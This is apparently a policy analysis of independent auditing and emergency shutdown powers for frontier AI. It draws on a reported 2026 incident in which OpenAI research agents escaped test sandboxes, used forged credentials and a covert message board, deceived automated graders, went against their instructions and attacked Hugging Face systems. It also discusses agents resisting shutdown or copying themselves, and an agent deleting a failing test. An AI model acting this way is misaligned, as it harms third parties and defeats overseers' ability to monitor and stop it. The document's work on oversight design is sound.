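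The comparison with AI is closest for audits of containment. A second team could examine the same test logs, or set off another unannounced alert, and see whether it reached the same result. Suppose an auditor falsified ten checks and each had an independent 20% chance of being repeated. The chance that the second team would repeat at least one of them is:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

No equivalent check exists for an auditor's opinion about how likely a model is to escape human control. Two competent, honest teams could disagree about that, so a bonus for agreeing with a second team might only teach auditors to guess that team's answer.

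The AI market is also much smaller. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, while only a handful of companies train frontier models, so losing one client would hurt an AI auditor more than losing one factory hurt an auditor in Gujarat. There is no public evidence that AI evaluators have invented results as Gujarat's auditors did, so the trial is better evidence of the direction of the pressure on AI auditors than of its size. Gujarat's regulator could also fine a plant or shut it down. A bad report has no automatic consequences in Illinois, so a truthful audit may change much less there.

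Non-experimental research on bond ratings is consistent with the trial's findings. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by bond sellers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by bond sellers probably had more business at stake.

### Registration and conflict rules

State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires AB 1405's registry of auditors to open by December 1, 2027. Auditors will have to list their certifications and describe their services and procedures, and the public will be able to report misconduct. The registry will make it easier to identify an auditor with a poor record, but its requirement to describe qualifications is much easier to meet than a test of them would be.

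The conflict rules are stricter. According to Mondaq, an auditor must decline an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. The ordinary audit fee presumably doesn't count, since otherwise no paid auditor could qualify. The state or a court may have to decide whether $400,000 in free computing counts, or the hope of being invited to do another audit.

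Auditors also can't assess their own earlier work. This could affect METR, which published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. If METR later audited whether Anthropic had arranged adequate testing of that model, it would partly be judging its own tests.

An audit firm also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. Someone who ran a developer's sandboxes, for example, would have to wait a year before auditing them. Auditors face no similar wait before joining a company they have audited. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes an earlier version that would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted law prohibits them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the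 company later has a reason to be lenient. Restoring the earlier ban would help, though it might also discourage some experts from becoming auditors.

Auditors must keep their records for ten years, so investigators of an incident in 2031 could find out what an auditor saw in 2029 but failed to mention. This should discourage careless work, but only if auditors expect someone to open the files. They are much more likely to expect this if inspections are random than if inspections happen only after a complaint.

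AB 1405 has two gaps in its coverage. It applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so its conflict rules might not cover a test of a model's hacking ability. It also exempts licensed accountants in good standing from some of its independence and reporting requirements, because they already answer to the California Board of Accountancy. This avoids duplicate rules, but a board set up to regulate accountants would have to investigate complaints about their audits of frontier AI.

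### Licensing and revocation

California's expert panel recommends that the state license verification organizations and revoke the licences of any that lose their independence or technical expertise. A licence is a stronger safeguard than registration because the state can check auditors' competence before they start work. SB 813 already provides for a voluntary version, in which organizations must demonstrate expertise in AI risk and then report each year on their methods, changes in governance and sources of funding.

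California also approves individual checkers. The state Air Resources Board's *Executive Order H-24-145* accredits a named person to verify companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports. Licensing individual lead auditors as well as their firms would stop someone with a record of careless work from simply moving to another firm.

The threat of losing a licence is credible only if other auditors can take over. If only three firms qualify and the state closes one, the other two may not have enough staff to finish its audits, so officials would be reluctant to act. Smaller penalties, such as fines or a ban on taking new clients, would be easier to use. Since 2002, the US has had a dedicated body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. Officials would still have to look for bad work, since Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they could lose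 their certification.

If licensed verification organizations each wrote their own tests, as the plan described by UA.News seems to allow, a company that could choose between them might pick the one with the easiest tests. The state could prevent this by requiring every organization to run a minimum set of tests.

The licensing plan may reach legislators soon. Governor Newsom said on November 23 that his administration had drafted a bill to put large developers under outside oversight, and he wants it passed before he leaves office, according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

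### Assignment and payment

The panel also suggests that California consider having state officials assign auditors, which would largely stop companies from shopping for one they prefer. The state could keep a list of qualified auditors, remove any with a conflict of interest and choose one at random. A company could object for a good reason, such as the auditor's work for a competitor, but it couldn't keep objecting until it got the auditor it wanted.

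An assigned auditor may get less cooperation than an invited one. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. The state could assign the compulsory audit and let companies invite other researchers for more open-ended work. But an evaluator that did both would still have a reason to please the company. Excluding such evaluators from compulsory audits would solve that problem but could also exclude the people who know the models best. A reasonable compromise would be to let them advise the audit team without deciding the findings.

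The European Union appointed a pool of 60 outside experts in June 2026, according to The Next Web. Officials can call on them for technical help without asking a developer to recommend anyone.

To stop developers from paying their own auditors, Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Companies could contribute according to their revenue, and the fund could pay each auditor a fixed rate. The industry would still supply much of the money, but no company could reduce an auditor's pay because of a bad report. The rate would have to cover the full cost of the work, or auditors would have the same reason to cut corners as they did in Gujarat. The companies also shouldn't control the fund, because they could then withhold money from all the auditors at once.

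The panel's proposed surcharge on audit fees would help fund CalCompute, a public computing service. It would do less for independence because companies could still pay their auditors directly. A 5% surcharge on five audits costing $4 million each would raise $1 million a year, two and a half times the value of the credits that METR used at OpenAI. Auditors could use public computing to analyse transcripts with open models, but they could test a developer's private model on it only if the developer gave them a copy, so they would still depend on the company for part of their work.

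### Who controls the findings

The panel wants regulators to receive unredacted findings. Regulators could then see what a company had removed from the public report, but not what the auditor had softened before finishing it. METR sent OpenAI six drafts, and a regulator that received only the last one could not see what had changed. The law could require auditors to send their first complete draft to the regulator and the company on the same day, and later to send the regulator the company's comments. The regulator would need enough technical staff to read the drafts and comments.

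In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. They want developers to use evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggest that each developer admit several groups and give them the same access its own safety staff have. If one group reported a problem that another had missed, readers would have a reason to look more closely. A developer would also find it harder to drop a group that criticized it without anyone noticing.

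### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In an executive order that month, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies to study whether every large frontier developer should have to host verification organizations for periodic audits and evaluations. The continuous testing he proposed in November would be much easier for people already on site.

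Evaluators who see the systems and talk to staff every day can learn about problems they wouldn't have thought to ask about in a formal request. But working closely with people makes it harder to criticise them. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat trial suggests that better incentives can counter some of this bias, but auditors there spent only about three days a year at each plant, while an embedded evaluator might spend months with the engineers.

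Regular rotation would limit these ties. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued for compulsory rotation of companies' financial auditors in 2002, but Congress didn't adopt it. A drawback in AI is that a new evaluator may need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Keeping the same organisation and replacing its staff at different times would preserve more of that knowledge, but the organisation would still want to keep its access.

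Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer can decide which evaluators to admit and when to end their access. A compulsory arrangement could let the state choose the evaluators, prevent the developer from removing them without the state's approval, and allow them to report directly to the regulator. It should also limit the advice evaluators give. Engineers will naturally ask an on-site evaluator how to repair a faulty sandbox, and if the evaluator tells them, someone else should audit the repair.

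## Designing and using an emergency shutdown power

An evaluator working inside a company may be the first to notice that a test has become dangerous, but can only ask the company to stop it. Several lawmakers want officials to be able to order a stop, but they are not proposing that the government carry out the shutdown itself. Anadolu Agency, Turkey's state news agency, notes that the main federal bill would not give officials direct access to developers' servers.

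### The ability to stop a model

A law can require companies to be able to shut down their models without giving any official the power to order a shutdown. California's SB 1047, which nearly became law in 2024, would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. A full shutdown meant ending the model's training and stopping the model and any modified versions the developer controlled. The attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law, but no official could have ordered an emergency shutdown without going to court.

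Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public", as quoted in TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. CalMatters attributes his later change of position to growing public alarm, and reports that he had been looking for a response to the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. In 2024, supporters of a shutdown duty had no comparable attack to cite.

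A company can stop an agent in several ways. It can end the program that carries out the model's proposed actions, which stops that agent but no others. It can stop inference (running a trained model to produce output) on its servers, which stops every agent that depends on them. It can also cancel the agents' passwords, cut their machines off from the network, and lock away the weights so that nobody restarts the model by mistake. Stopping inference is usually the most dependable method, because an agent can't choose its next action without inference. However, programs the agent has already started on other machines may keep running.

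The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or uses, and shut the technology down, but it doesn't mention training. According to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, California's November recommendations would have companies prepare with their cloud providers to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Congress should also require companies to be able to halt training, since the first warning signs at OpenAI came from agents in training.

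An untested shutdown procedure may fail when someone needs it. California's plan would have independent technical bodies periodically test the procedures and check whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. A useful test would measure how long all the agents take to stop and check whether they can reach the controls. It would also check the company's list of its models, since OpenAI at first missed one version of the research model it was shutting down.

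The federal bill is weaker on testing. It leaves the details to rules that the Department of Homeland Security must issue within 90 days of enactment. The department has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for how to shut a model down, so companies could have to meet the rules for three months before they see the guidance. The bill also excuses a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Thirty days is reasonable for a mistake in a form but too generous for a shutdown system that doesn't work.

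### Who can order a stop now, and who might later

The European Union has the closest existing power. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can tell the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the power applies to models on the EU market, and the act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. The Commission can also begin with a structured dialogue with the company, which makes sense for a persistent safety problem but not for an attack that began a few hours ago.

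In June 2026, the US government used export law to halt foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export law can work quickly because the Commerce Department can notify a single company that it needs a licence without first writing a general rule. But export law only controls who may receive a technology, so an agent in an American data centre could keep attacking other companies while its developer obeyed an export order.

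In an urgent case, a court can also issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing from the company. The government still needs a legal claim, such as public nuisance, and has to explain the danger to a judge who may know little about AI.

A proposed California ballot measure would create a more permanent authority. *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), an assessment by the legislature's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office, describes a seven-member commission that could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm and, in limited circumstances, delay an expansion of an AI system's capabilities. Fines could reach 20% of a company's California revenue, and people could face two to six years in prison for certain wilful violations. The office estimates that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid by the companies it regulates.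 According to UA.News, California still had no emergency shutdown power in November, so the measure has not taken effect.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Would developers have to be able to stop their models? | What could officials do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes | Ask a court to intervene |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Pending in Congress | Yes | Order measures up to a shutdown after a covered incident |
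| California, November recommendations | Not law | Yes, and they would have to demonstrate it | Order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
| California ballot measure | Not in effect | They would need a plan that addresses loss of human control | Issue emergency orders and delay some capability expansions |
| EU AI Act | In force | Not specifically | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market |
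| US export law | In force | No | Restrict foreign access |

California's recommendations also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. The cap would limit a type of research over months or years. Enforcing it would require a regulator that can measure such research and check compliance, so the legislature should keep this power separate from the emergency shutdown power.

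### What triggers an order

Under the federal bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
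- It pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing, so the July attack might not have qualified, as Anadolu Agency notes.

The harm thresholds are much lower than the 50 casualties or $1 billion in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but waiting for a tenth death would still mean acting late. The other triggers allow earlier action, but the one for loss of control has no minimum level of danger. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug and it deletes the test that revealed the bug, the agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. A Secretary who wanted to act against a particular company could probably find an incident like this, and would then be limited mainly by the bill's requirement that the response be proportionate.

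The bill is also weak against people who misuse a model. If a terrorist group gets a model to help design a weapon, the model may pursue the group's goal without sabotaging or concealing anything. The Secretary might then have no clear basis for an order until people died. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over any system "that can cause catastrophic harm", which is broader than the bill's text.

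California's proposed trigger would let the state act before harm occurs. Saxena reports that the state could order a shutdown when a system poses an imminent danger and its developer "cannot or will not contain it". The word "cannot" matters because a cooperative company that has lost control of its agents may need help more urgently than one that is arguing with officials. The best trigger would probably combine parts of both proposals by requiring evidence that serious harm is imminent or under way, from misuse or from the model's own conduct, and that the developer isn't containing it fast enough. Sabotage of a shutdown instruction could be strong evidence of both conditions.

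### How much evidence, and who decides

The federal bill sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's determination. California's report would require compelling evidence, according to UA.News. The effect of that standard depends on what the evidence must show. Officials might have compelling evidence that an agent has entered a power company's control system but think there is only a 10% chance that it will cause a blackout. They would have to wait if the law required compelling evidence that a blackout would happen, but could act if it required compelling evidence of a serious risk. The legislature should choose the second wording and require officials to write down the facts they relied on and what was still unknown.

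Those facts should come from more than one source. In the first hour, an official could ask the developer which agents are running, ask the victim whether the attack is continuing, and ask any outside evaluator on site whether the developer's answers match its systems. A developer's refusal to answer is also relevant evidence. Officials can't rely on the bill's incident reports for these facts, because companies would have 15 days to file them.

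Under the federal bill, the Secretary acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks. The Secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but does not need their agreement. This arrangement is fast, but it gives one political appointee a lot of power. A commission like the one in the California ballot measure would make abuse harder, though contacting its seven members would take longer than contacting one official. A law could let a single official issue an order that expires after 72 hours and require a commission or a judge to approve any extension.

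### Carrying out the order

A full shutdown should rarely be the only choice. Under the federal bill, the department would consider slowing a model's output, limiting its users or computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the model, shutting it down, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Disabling internet access for agents, for example, might end an attack while leaving ordinary chat available. California's plan would require the least restrictive measure sufficient to remove the threat.

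A shutdown order must be precise enough for engineers to follow. An order to "shut down the model" leaves open whether the company must also stop modified versions, training runs and copies on a cloud provider's machines. A better order would list these with a deadline for each. It would also let the company run the model in isolation for an investigation.

The federal bill also requires a company under an order to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of how a system runs), notify operators and users, and confirm that it has carried out the order, all as soon as practicable. Telemetry might not include complete transcripts, so the bill should explicitly cover them. It should also require the company to warn the organisations its agents have attacked, because the notice to users may never reach them.

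The department then has to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Inspectors could compare server logs and network traffic with the company's list of models. Confirming that known agents had stopped would be easier than confirming that no unknown copy was running, which is a good reason to check the list before an emergency.

A company that disobeys an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day. The penalty would be severe for the smallest of these, but a company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might prefer to pay. The department would have to hold a hearing before imposing the penalty. In the meantime, it could ask the attorney general to seek a court order, and executives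 who defied a judge would risk being held in contempt.

### Court review and lifting the order

US law already allows officials to act before a hearing in some emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a federal power to halt dangerous mining immediately, partly because mining companies could get a prompt hearing afterwards. An AI shutdown law would need a similar safeguard.

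Under the federal bill, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, which stays in force while the company seeks reconsideration. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order, but this could take a long time because the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

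Aviation law uses the same two time limits as the bill, but with a better reviewer. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends an airline's certificate in an emergency, the airline has 48 hours to challenge the claim that there is an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, must decide within five days. Congress could keep the bill's deadlines and move the first review from the Secretary to a judge or an independent board. Under California's plan, an order would take effect immediately pending judicial review, but the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction.

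California would also require officials to rescind an order once the imminent danger has passed. The federal bill has no expiry date and no procedure for lifting an order, so a temporary order could last for months because no official wants to be responsible for ending it. Automatic expiry would force officials to justify each extension. They should decide early what the company must show before it restarts, such as a successful test of the repaired sandbox.

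After an order, the Secretary would have to send Congress a report identifying the company, the actions ordered and the determination behind them. The bill sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require anyone to assess whether the order worked. It also exempts the company's nonpublic information from public records laws, so the public might learn little about why officials acted. In California, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each order. If that office had advised officials to issue the order, someone else should review its advice.

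### What a shutdown cannot reach

A shutdown order works only on computers whose operators are willing or obliged to obey it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model without the developer's help. Hugging Face did this in July, when it used GLM-5.2 on its own machines to investigate the attack. An order to the model's developer would not have stopped that copy. Al Bayan reports that California's panel acknowledges that it is difficult to disable models already running on independent outside servers.

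A shutdown order is harder to enforce on stolen weights, because the thief has no reason to obey it. Officials could ask cloud providers and file-hosting sites to remove any copies they find, but a thief with enough computers could keep one running privately. A law that required developers to be able to stop every copy would in effect ban the open release of weights. TIME reports that critics of SB 1047 feared it would crush the open-source AI community. However, the bill's definition of a full shutdown covered only models and versions the developer controlled. Protection against models outside anyone's control has to come earlier, from securing weights against theft and testing models thoroughly before publishing them.

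A shutdown can't undo harm already done. Malicious software that Claude Mythos 5 published in one of Anthropic's tests ran on 15 real systems, and stopping the model wouldn't have removed it. Stolen passwords still work until someone changes them, and stolen data can't be returned in any useful sense. Responders would have to clean up the affected systems while the developer stopped its agents.

After one model is shut down, other models may continue the same activity. A different unreleased model carried out part of the July 19 activity against OpenAI's own systems, so an order limited to the main research model would not have covered it. When officials order a company to shut down a particular model, they should therefore consider also ordering it to stop an activity, such as all hacking tests with internet-connected tools.

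### What a shutdown interrupts

Stopping a research model that only the developer uses may waste some of the company's time and computing power, but stopping a popular product could disrupt thousands of organisations that had nothing to do with the incident. A hospital might lose a tool that summarises patients' records, and a software company's own product might stop working. Some customers could be using the model to defend their networks against the attack that led to the order.

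An earlier version of the model could keep some services running, but it may lack features that customers' products depend on, and it may share the flaw that caused the emergency. Large customers in critical services should therefore practise switching to another developer's model or to manual work. The federal bill directs the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the shutdown rules, but it doesn't compensate customers for an order that later proves unnecessary.

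### Deciding when an order is worth its cost

A simple rule can help officials compare these costs with the harm they hope to prevent. An order is worthwhile when:

p × L × a > C

Here p is the probability of harm without the order, L is the loss if the harm happens, a is the share of that loss the order would avoid, and C is the cost of the interruption.

Suppose officials fear that agents running on a commercial model will attack a payments network. All the numbers in this example are invented. The attack would cause a loss of $2 billion, a full shutdown would avoid half of it, and the interruption would cost $50 million. The order breaks even when p is:

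50 ÷ (2,000 × 0.5) = 5%

Whether a shutdown order is worthwhile then depends on how often the warning is a false alarm. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 such situations are real emergencies. A monitoring system raises an alert in 90 of the real emergencies and in 10% of the 9,900 harmless situations, or 990. Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts, or 8.3%, are real. An order would avoid an expected loss of about $83 million at a cost of $50 million, so it is worthwhile. If the system raised an alert in 20% of the harmless situations, only 4.3% of alerts would be real. An order would then avoid an expected loss of about $43 million and would no longer be worthwhile.

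Even in the favourable case, 11 out of 12 orders would turn out unnecessary. Officials who followed the rule perfectly would usually look incompetent and might become reluctant to act. Courts and legislators should judge an order by what the official could have known when issuing it.

Officials could also take a step more limited than a full shutdown, such as disabling the agents' internet tools. Suppose this would cost $5 million and avoid 30% of the loss. The table shows the expected benefit of each measure minus its cost.

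| Probability of harm | Full shutdown | Disabling internet tools |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | −$7 million | +$21 million |
| 8.3% | +$33 million | +$45 million |
| 20% | +$150 million | +$115 million |

At 8.3%, disabling the internet tools is better than a full shutdown, which is still better than doing nothing. A full shutdown becomes the better choice only above about 11%. This supports California's preference for the least restrictive measure, provided the measure is strong enough.

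The share of loss avoided, a, should include only the loss that the order itself prevents. If there is a 90% chance that the developer will stop the agents just as quickly without an order, a falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Even with a 20% probability of harm, the order would avoid an expected loss of only $20 million, less than it costs. Officials can often learn more from calling the developer than from refining their estimate of the danger. They should keep the call short, though, because a shrinks as the damage accumulates.

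The calculation changes most for an internal test model. If stopping it costs $1 million and the other figures stay the same, a shutdown order is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 0.1%. A law could therefore reasonably let officials stop a test on much weaker evidence than they would need to withdraw a product.

Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, and the rule becomes useless if officials choose numbers to justify a decision they have already made. It also covers only money, though a shutdown and an attack could each kill people. It is mainly useful for preparing for an emergency. Officials could work through several scenarios, find out which unknowns change the answer, and arrange to get that information quickly when an emergency happens.

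### Objections to a shutdown power

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the federal bill is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve the emergencies it is meant for. The danger of abuse is real because the bill's loss-of-control trigger is broad and the first appeal goes to the official who issued the order. A president could threaten to shut down a company that had criticised the government, and the threat might work even if a court would eventually reject the order. Narrower triggers, written reasons, automatic expiry and an independent review within days would remove much of this danger. Without them, opponents have good grounds to vote against the bill.

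Thierer also thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a power immediately against a cyber intrusion. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to spread from one Hugging Face server to several clusters, so an official who first had to find the right person at the company and learn what inference is would probably be too late. But this objection applies mostly to an unprepared government. Officials with technical staff, a 24-hour contact at each developer and regular drills could still be useful in an incident that lasted days, if someone had detected it.

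Thierer was less persuasive when he said that the system in the Hugging Face attack did what someone had directed it to do. He said this in July, before METR reported that the agents had gone against their instructions.

His warning about a "false baseline of safety" resembles Newsom's reason for vetoing SB 1047. Companies may meet the government's minimum and stop there. This could happen if the minimum is a written plan. It matters less if inspectors regularly time how long a company takes to stop its agents, because a company that passes has shown it can stop them quickly, even if it does nothing more.

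Competition with other countries is a harder issue. Reason compares the bill to American drone regulation, which it blames for holding back the commercial industry with years of approvals and paperwork. A shutdown power differs because it doesn't require approval before release. A company that never has an emergency would pay mainly to build and test its shutdown system. Investors may still worry that an official could suspend a company's main product, and customers might choose a foreign model to avoid that risk.

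Companies may not escape emergency rules in China, however. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities are extending their emergency response system, which covers prevention, warning, response and recovery, to advanced AI. The concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning were still being developed. This weakens the claim that only American companies would face government intervention, though it doesn't show that China would shut down one of its leading models when an American competitor was ahead.

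### What the companies stopped voluntarily

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in July 2026 without being ordered to. OpenAI first stopped testing after agents compromised its package service. It resumed two days later, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

After the July 19 alert, OpenAI expanded its response in stages over ten days, starting with the test runs and ending with the last version of its research model. Anthropic started with a broader stop, halting all its cyber evaluations before identifying any of its three incidents.

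Anthropic's approach was better suited to uncertainty, because it didn't depend on knowing which model or test was at fault. It was also easier for Anthropic, which was reviewing past tests, while OpenAI was responding to agents that were still reading its stored secrets. Both companies were stopping tests and research, which is much cheaper than withdrawing a product from paying customers, so their decisions are weak evidence of whether either would voluntarily withdraw a product.

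The brief stop in early July is the best argument for giving someone outside the company a role. OpenAI itself decided that its repairs were good enough, and its leaders didn't know that agents had been working together. In September, several industry leaders endorsed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call to slow down AI development, according to CalMatters. A voluntary slowdown would still let each company decide when its tests were safe to resume. An emergency order could require an outside check before a restart, even if the company had stopped the agents itself.

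## Checking the proposals against the Hugging Face case

OpenAI's restart of its hacking tests on July 7 was one of several moments when an outside rule might have changed what happened to Hugging Face. SB 53's reporting duty already applied to OpenAI, but no American audit requirement or dedicated shutdown power was in force. Any account of what these rules would have done is therefore inferred from OpenAI's chronology and the wording of each law, bill or recommendation. It also assumes that OpenAI would otherwise have acted as it did, although a company that expects inspectors may take more care.

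### When a report would have been due

A reporting deadline starts at discovery, and OpenAI could have dated its discovery to any of three events. Around May 26, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, staff traced a network alert to agents working on ExploitGym and let the run continue. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the breach that Hugging Face had announced.

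| Date of discovery | 48-hour deadline | 15-day deadline | Timing compared with the attack of July 11–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | May 28 | June 10 | Both deadlines fall at least a month before it |
| June 27 | June 29 | July 12 | 48 hours ends 12 days before it; 15 days ends during it |
| July 20 | July 22 | August 4 | Both deadlines fall after it |

Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours brings the report forward by 13 days. Treating the May event as an incident, rather than waiting until July 20, brings it forward by 55 days. The shorter deadline affects whether the state receives the report before the attack only if the clock starts on June 27. If it starts on July 20, both deadlines fall after OpenAI's public announcement on July 21.

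SB 53's reporting deadline probably wouldn't have started running on either of the earlier dates, because nobody had been hurt. The best argument for June 27 is that agents had used a forged credential to gain administrator access the day before, which resembles a deceptive technique for subverting controls. But Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Staff had just advised that the run could continue, so they were unlikely to conclude that the deception demonstrated such an increase.

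Even the July attack might not have qualified. OpenAI found that its models had tried to deceive the automated graders, but found little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers. The graders score tests, so they are arguably not part of a developer's controls or monitoring.

The case suggests that a 48-hour deadline would have changed nothing by itself, while a broader definition of an incident could have led to a report in time. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends that companies set thresholds for unauthorized access, scanning, credential use and attempts to bypass controls. The events of May and June would both have met a legal definition based on that list. California may have to choose its definition soon. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports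 that Newsom plans an executive order to let agencies start work on new AI rules before the legislature passes them.

An early report might not have prevented the attack. California's Office of Emergency Services could have read it and asked questions, but could not have ordered OpenAI to stop. The report's main effect would probably have been inside the company. Someone would have had to describe the message board in writing by June 29, so the leaders who handled the July 5 response might have known about it before the tests restarted. This is less certain than the dates, because a legal team could file a report that no security leader reads.

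A report in May might have done more. OpenAI says the agents that set up a new message board on July 8 had trained while the earlier board and its internet access were available. If OpenAI had closed both in late May, its research model would have had less opportunity to learn this behaviour. But nobody has shown by experiment how much the training mattered.

SB 53 does not require OpenAI to warn Hugging Face, but a warning might have been more useful than a report to the state. In May, agents used six login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed. If OpenAI had examined the agents' transcripts and warned Hugging Face, the platform could have searched its public datasets for other exposed credentials, such as the 14 that an agent found on July 10.

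SB 53 gave OpenAI another chance to mention the problem, in the recurring report on internal use that the law firm O'Melveny describes. If the reports follow calendar quarters, one covering May and June would have been due around the start of July. OpenAI could have omitted these events if it didn't think they affected catastrophic risk.

### What auditors would have examined

Illinois's governor signed the state's audit law on July 6, the day before OpenAI restarted its tests, but the first audits aren't due until 2028. California's SB 1047 would have applied in time if Newsom had signed it in 2024. According to LegiPlex, it would have required yearly outside audits from January 1, 2026, and let the attorney general see the unredacted report on request.

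SB 1047 might also have applied to models that a company never releases. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes risk assessments, subject to outside auditing, that developers would have had to complete before using or releasing a model. OpenAI could have argued that a hacking test was part of assessing the model and so didn't count as use.

A yearly visit would probably have missed the events themselves. Suppose auditors spent four weeks at OpenAI, starting on a random day of the year. The period from the first warning on May 26 to the attack on July 11 lasted 46 days, so the chance that the visit overlapped with it is:

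(46 + 28) ÷ 365 ≈ 20%

Auditors could have found a long-standing weakness on any visit, but they might not have looked for it in a framework audit. The table gives the inferred result for each main failure.

| What failed | Yearly audit against the company's framework | Continuous or embedded verification |
|---|---|---|
| Research infrastructure | Examined only if the framework made promises about test environments | Examined if verifiers had access to research systems |
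| Shared credentials | Examined only if the framework restricted them | Probably found in a technical inspection |
| Escalation between teams | Auditors would read the procedure, but might not see it in use | Verifiers could follow real alerts from one team to another |
| Decision to let the June run continue | Examined afterwards, if at all | Possibly challenged the same day, if verifiers saw the alert |

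An earlier audit might have found OpenAI's shared credentials and prevented the June compromise, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the July one. OpenAI had deliberately given many research workloads the same login for its package service, and agents used that login in June to gain administrator access. OpenAI stopped giving the login to new workloads on July 5 and 6, but agents still reached the internet on July 8 through a weakness that OpenAI hadn't known about.

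A framework audit would have had difficulty faulting the June 27 decision unless the framework said when staff must stop a run. OpenAI says its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research workloads. Its new procedure is much easier to audit because staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. On June 27 staff confirmed that the activity was real, so they would have had to pause the run if that rule had applied to the alert.

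Continuous verification would have had a better chance, but more people on site wouldn't have been enough. One of OpenAI's own teams noticed a problem in May, and the tests continued. Outside verifiers would have needed direct access to the alerts and someone to report to if the responders disagreed with them.

The verifiers' best opportunity would have been the two days before the July 7 restart. A quick retest of the repairs might have falsely reassured them. OpenAI's chronology lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on July 6, but agents got through about 35 hours later. Verifiers would have learned more by asking why the agents had attacked the package service. OpenAI had preserved the service's storage, and some responders already knew about the message board. This suggests that continuous verification could have prevented the Hugging Face attack if the verifiers had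 asked that question and had the power to delay the restart.

### Whether a shutdown order could have reached the agents

The intrusion ended on July 13, six days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity. No shutdown order could have interrupted it, because neither company knew at the time that OpenAI's agents were responsible. An order could in theory have reduced the later damage to OpenAI's own systems. But on July 19 agents began reading stored secrets about two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so officials would have had to hear about the problem and issue an order within that time.

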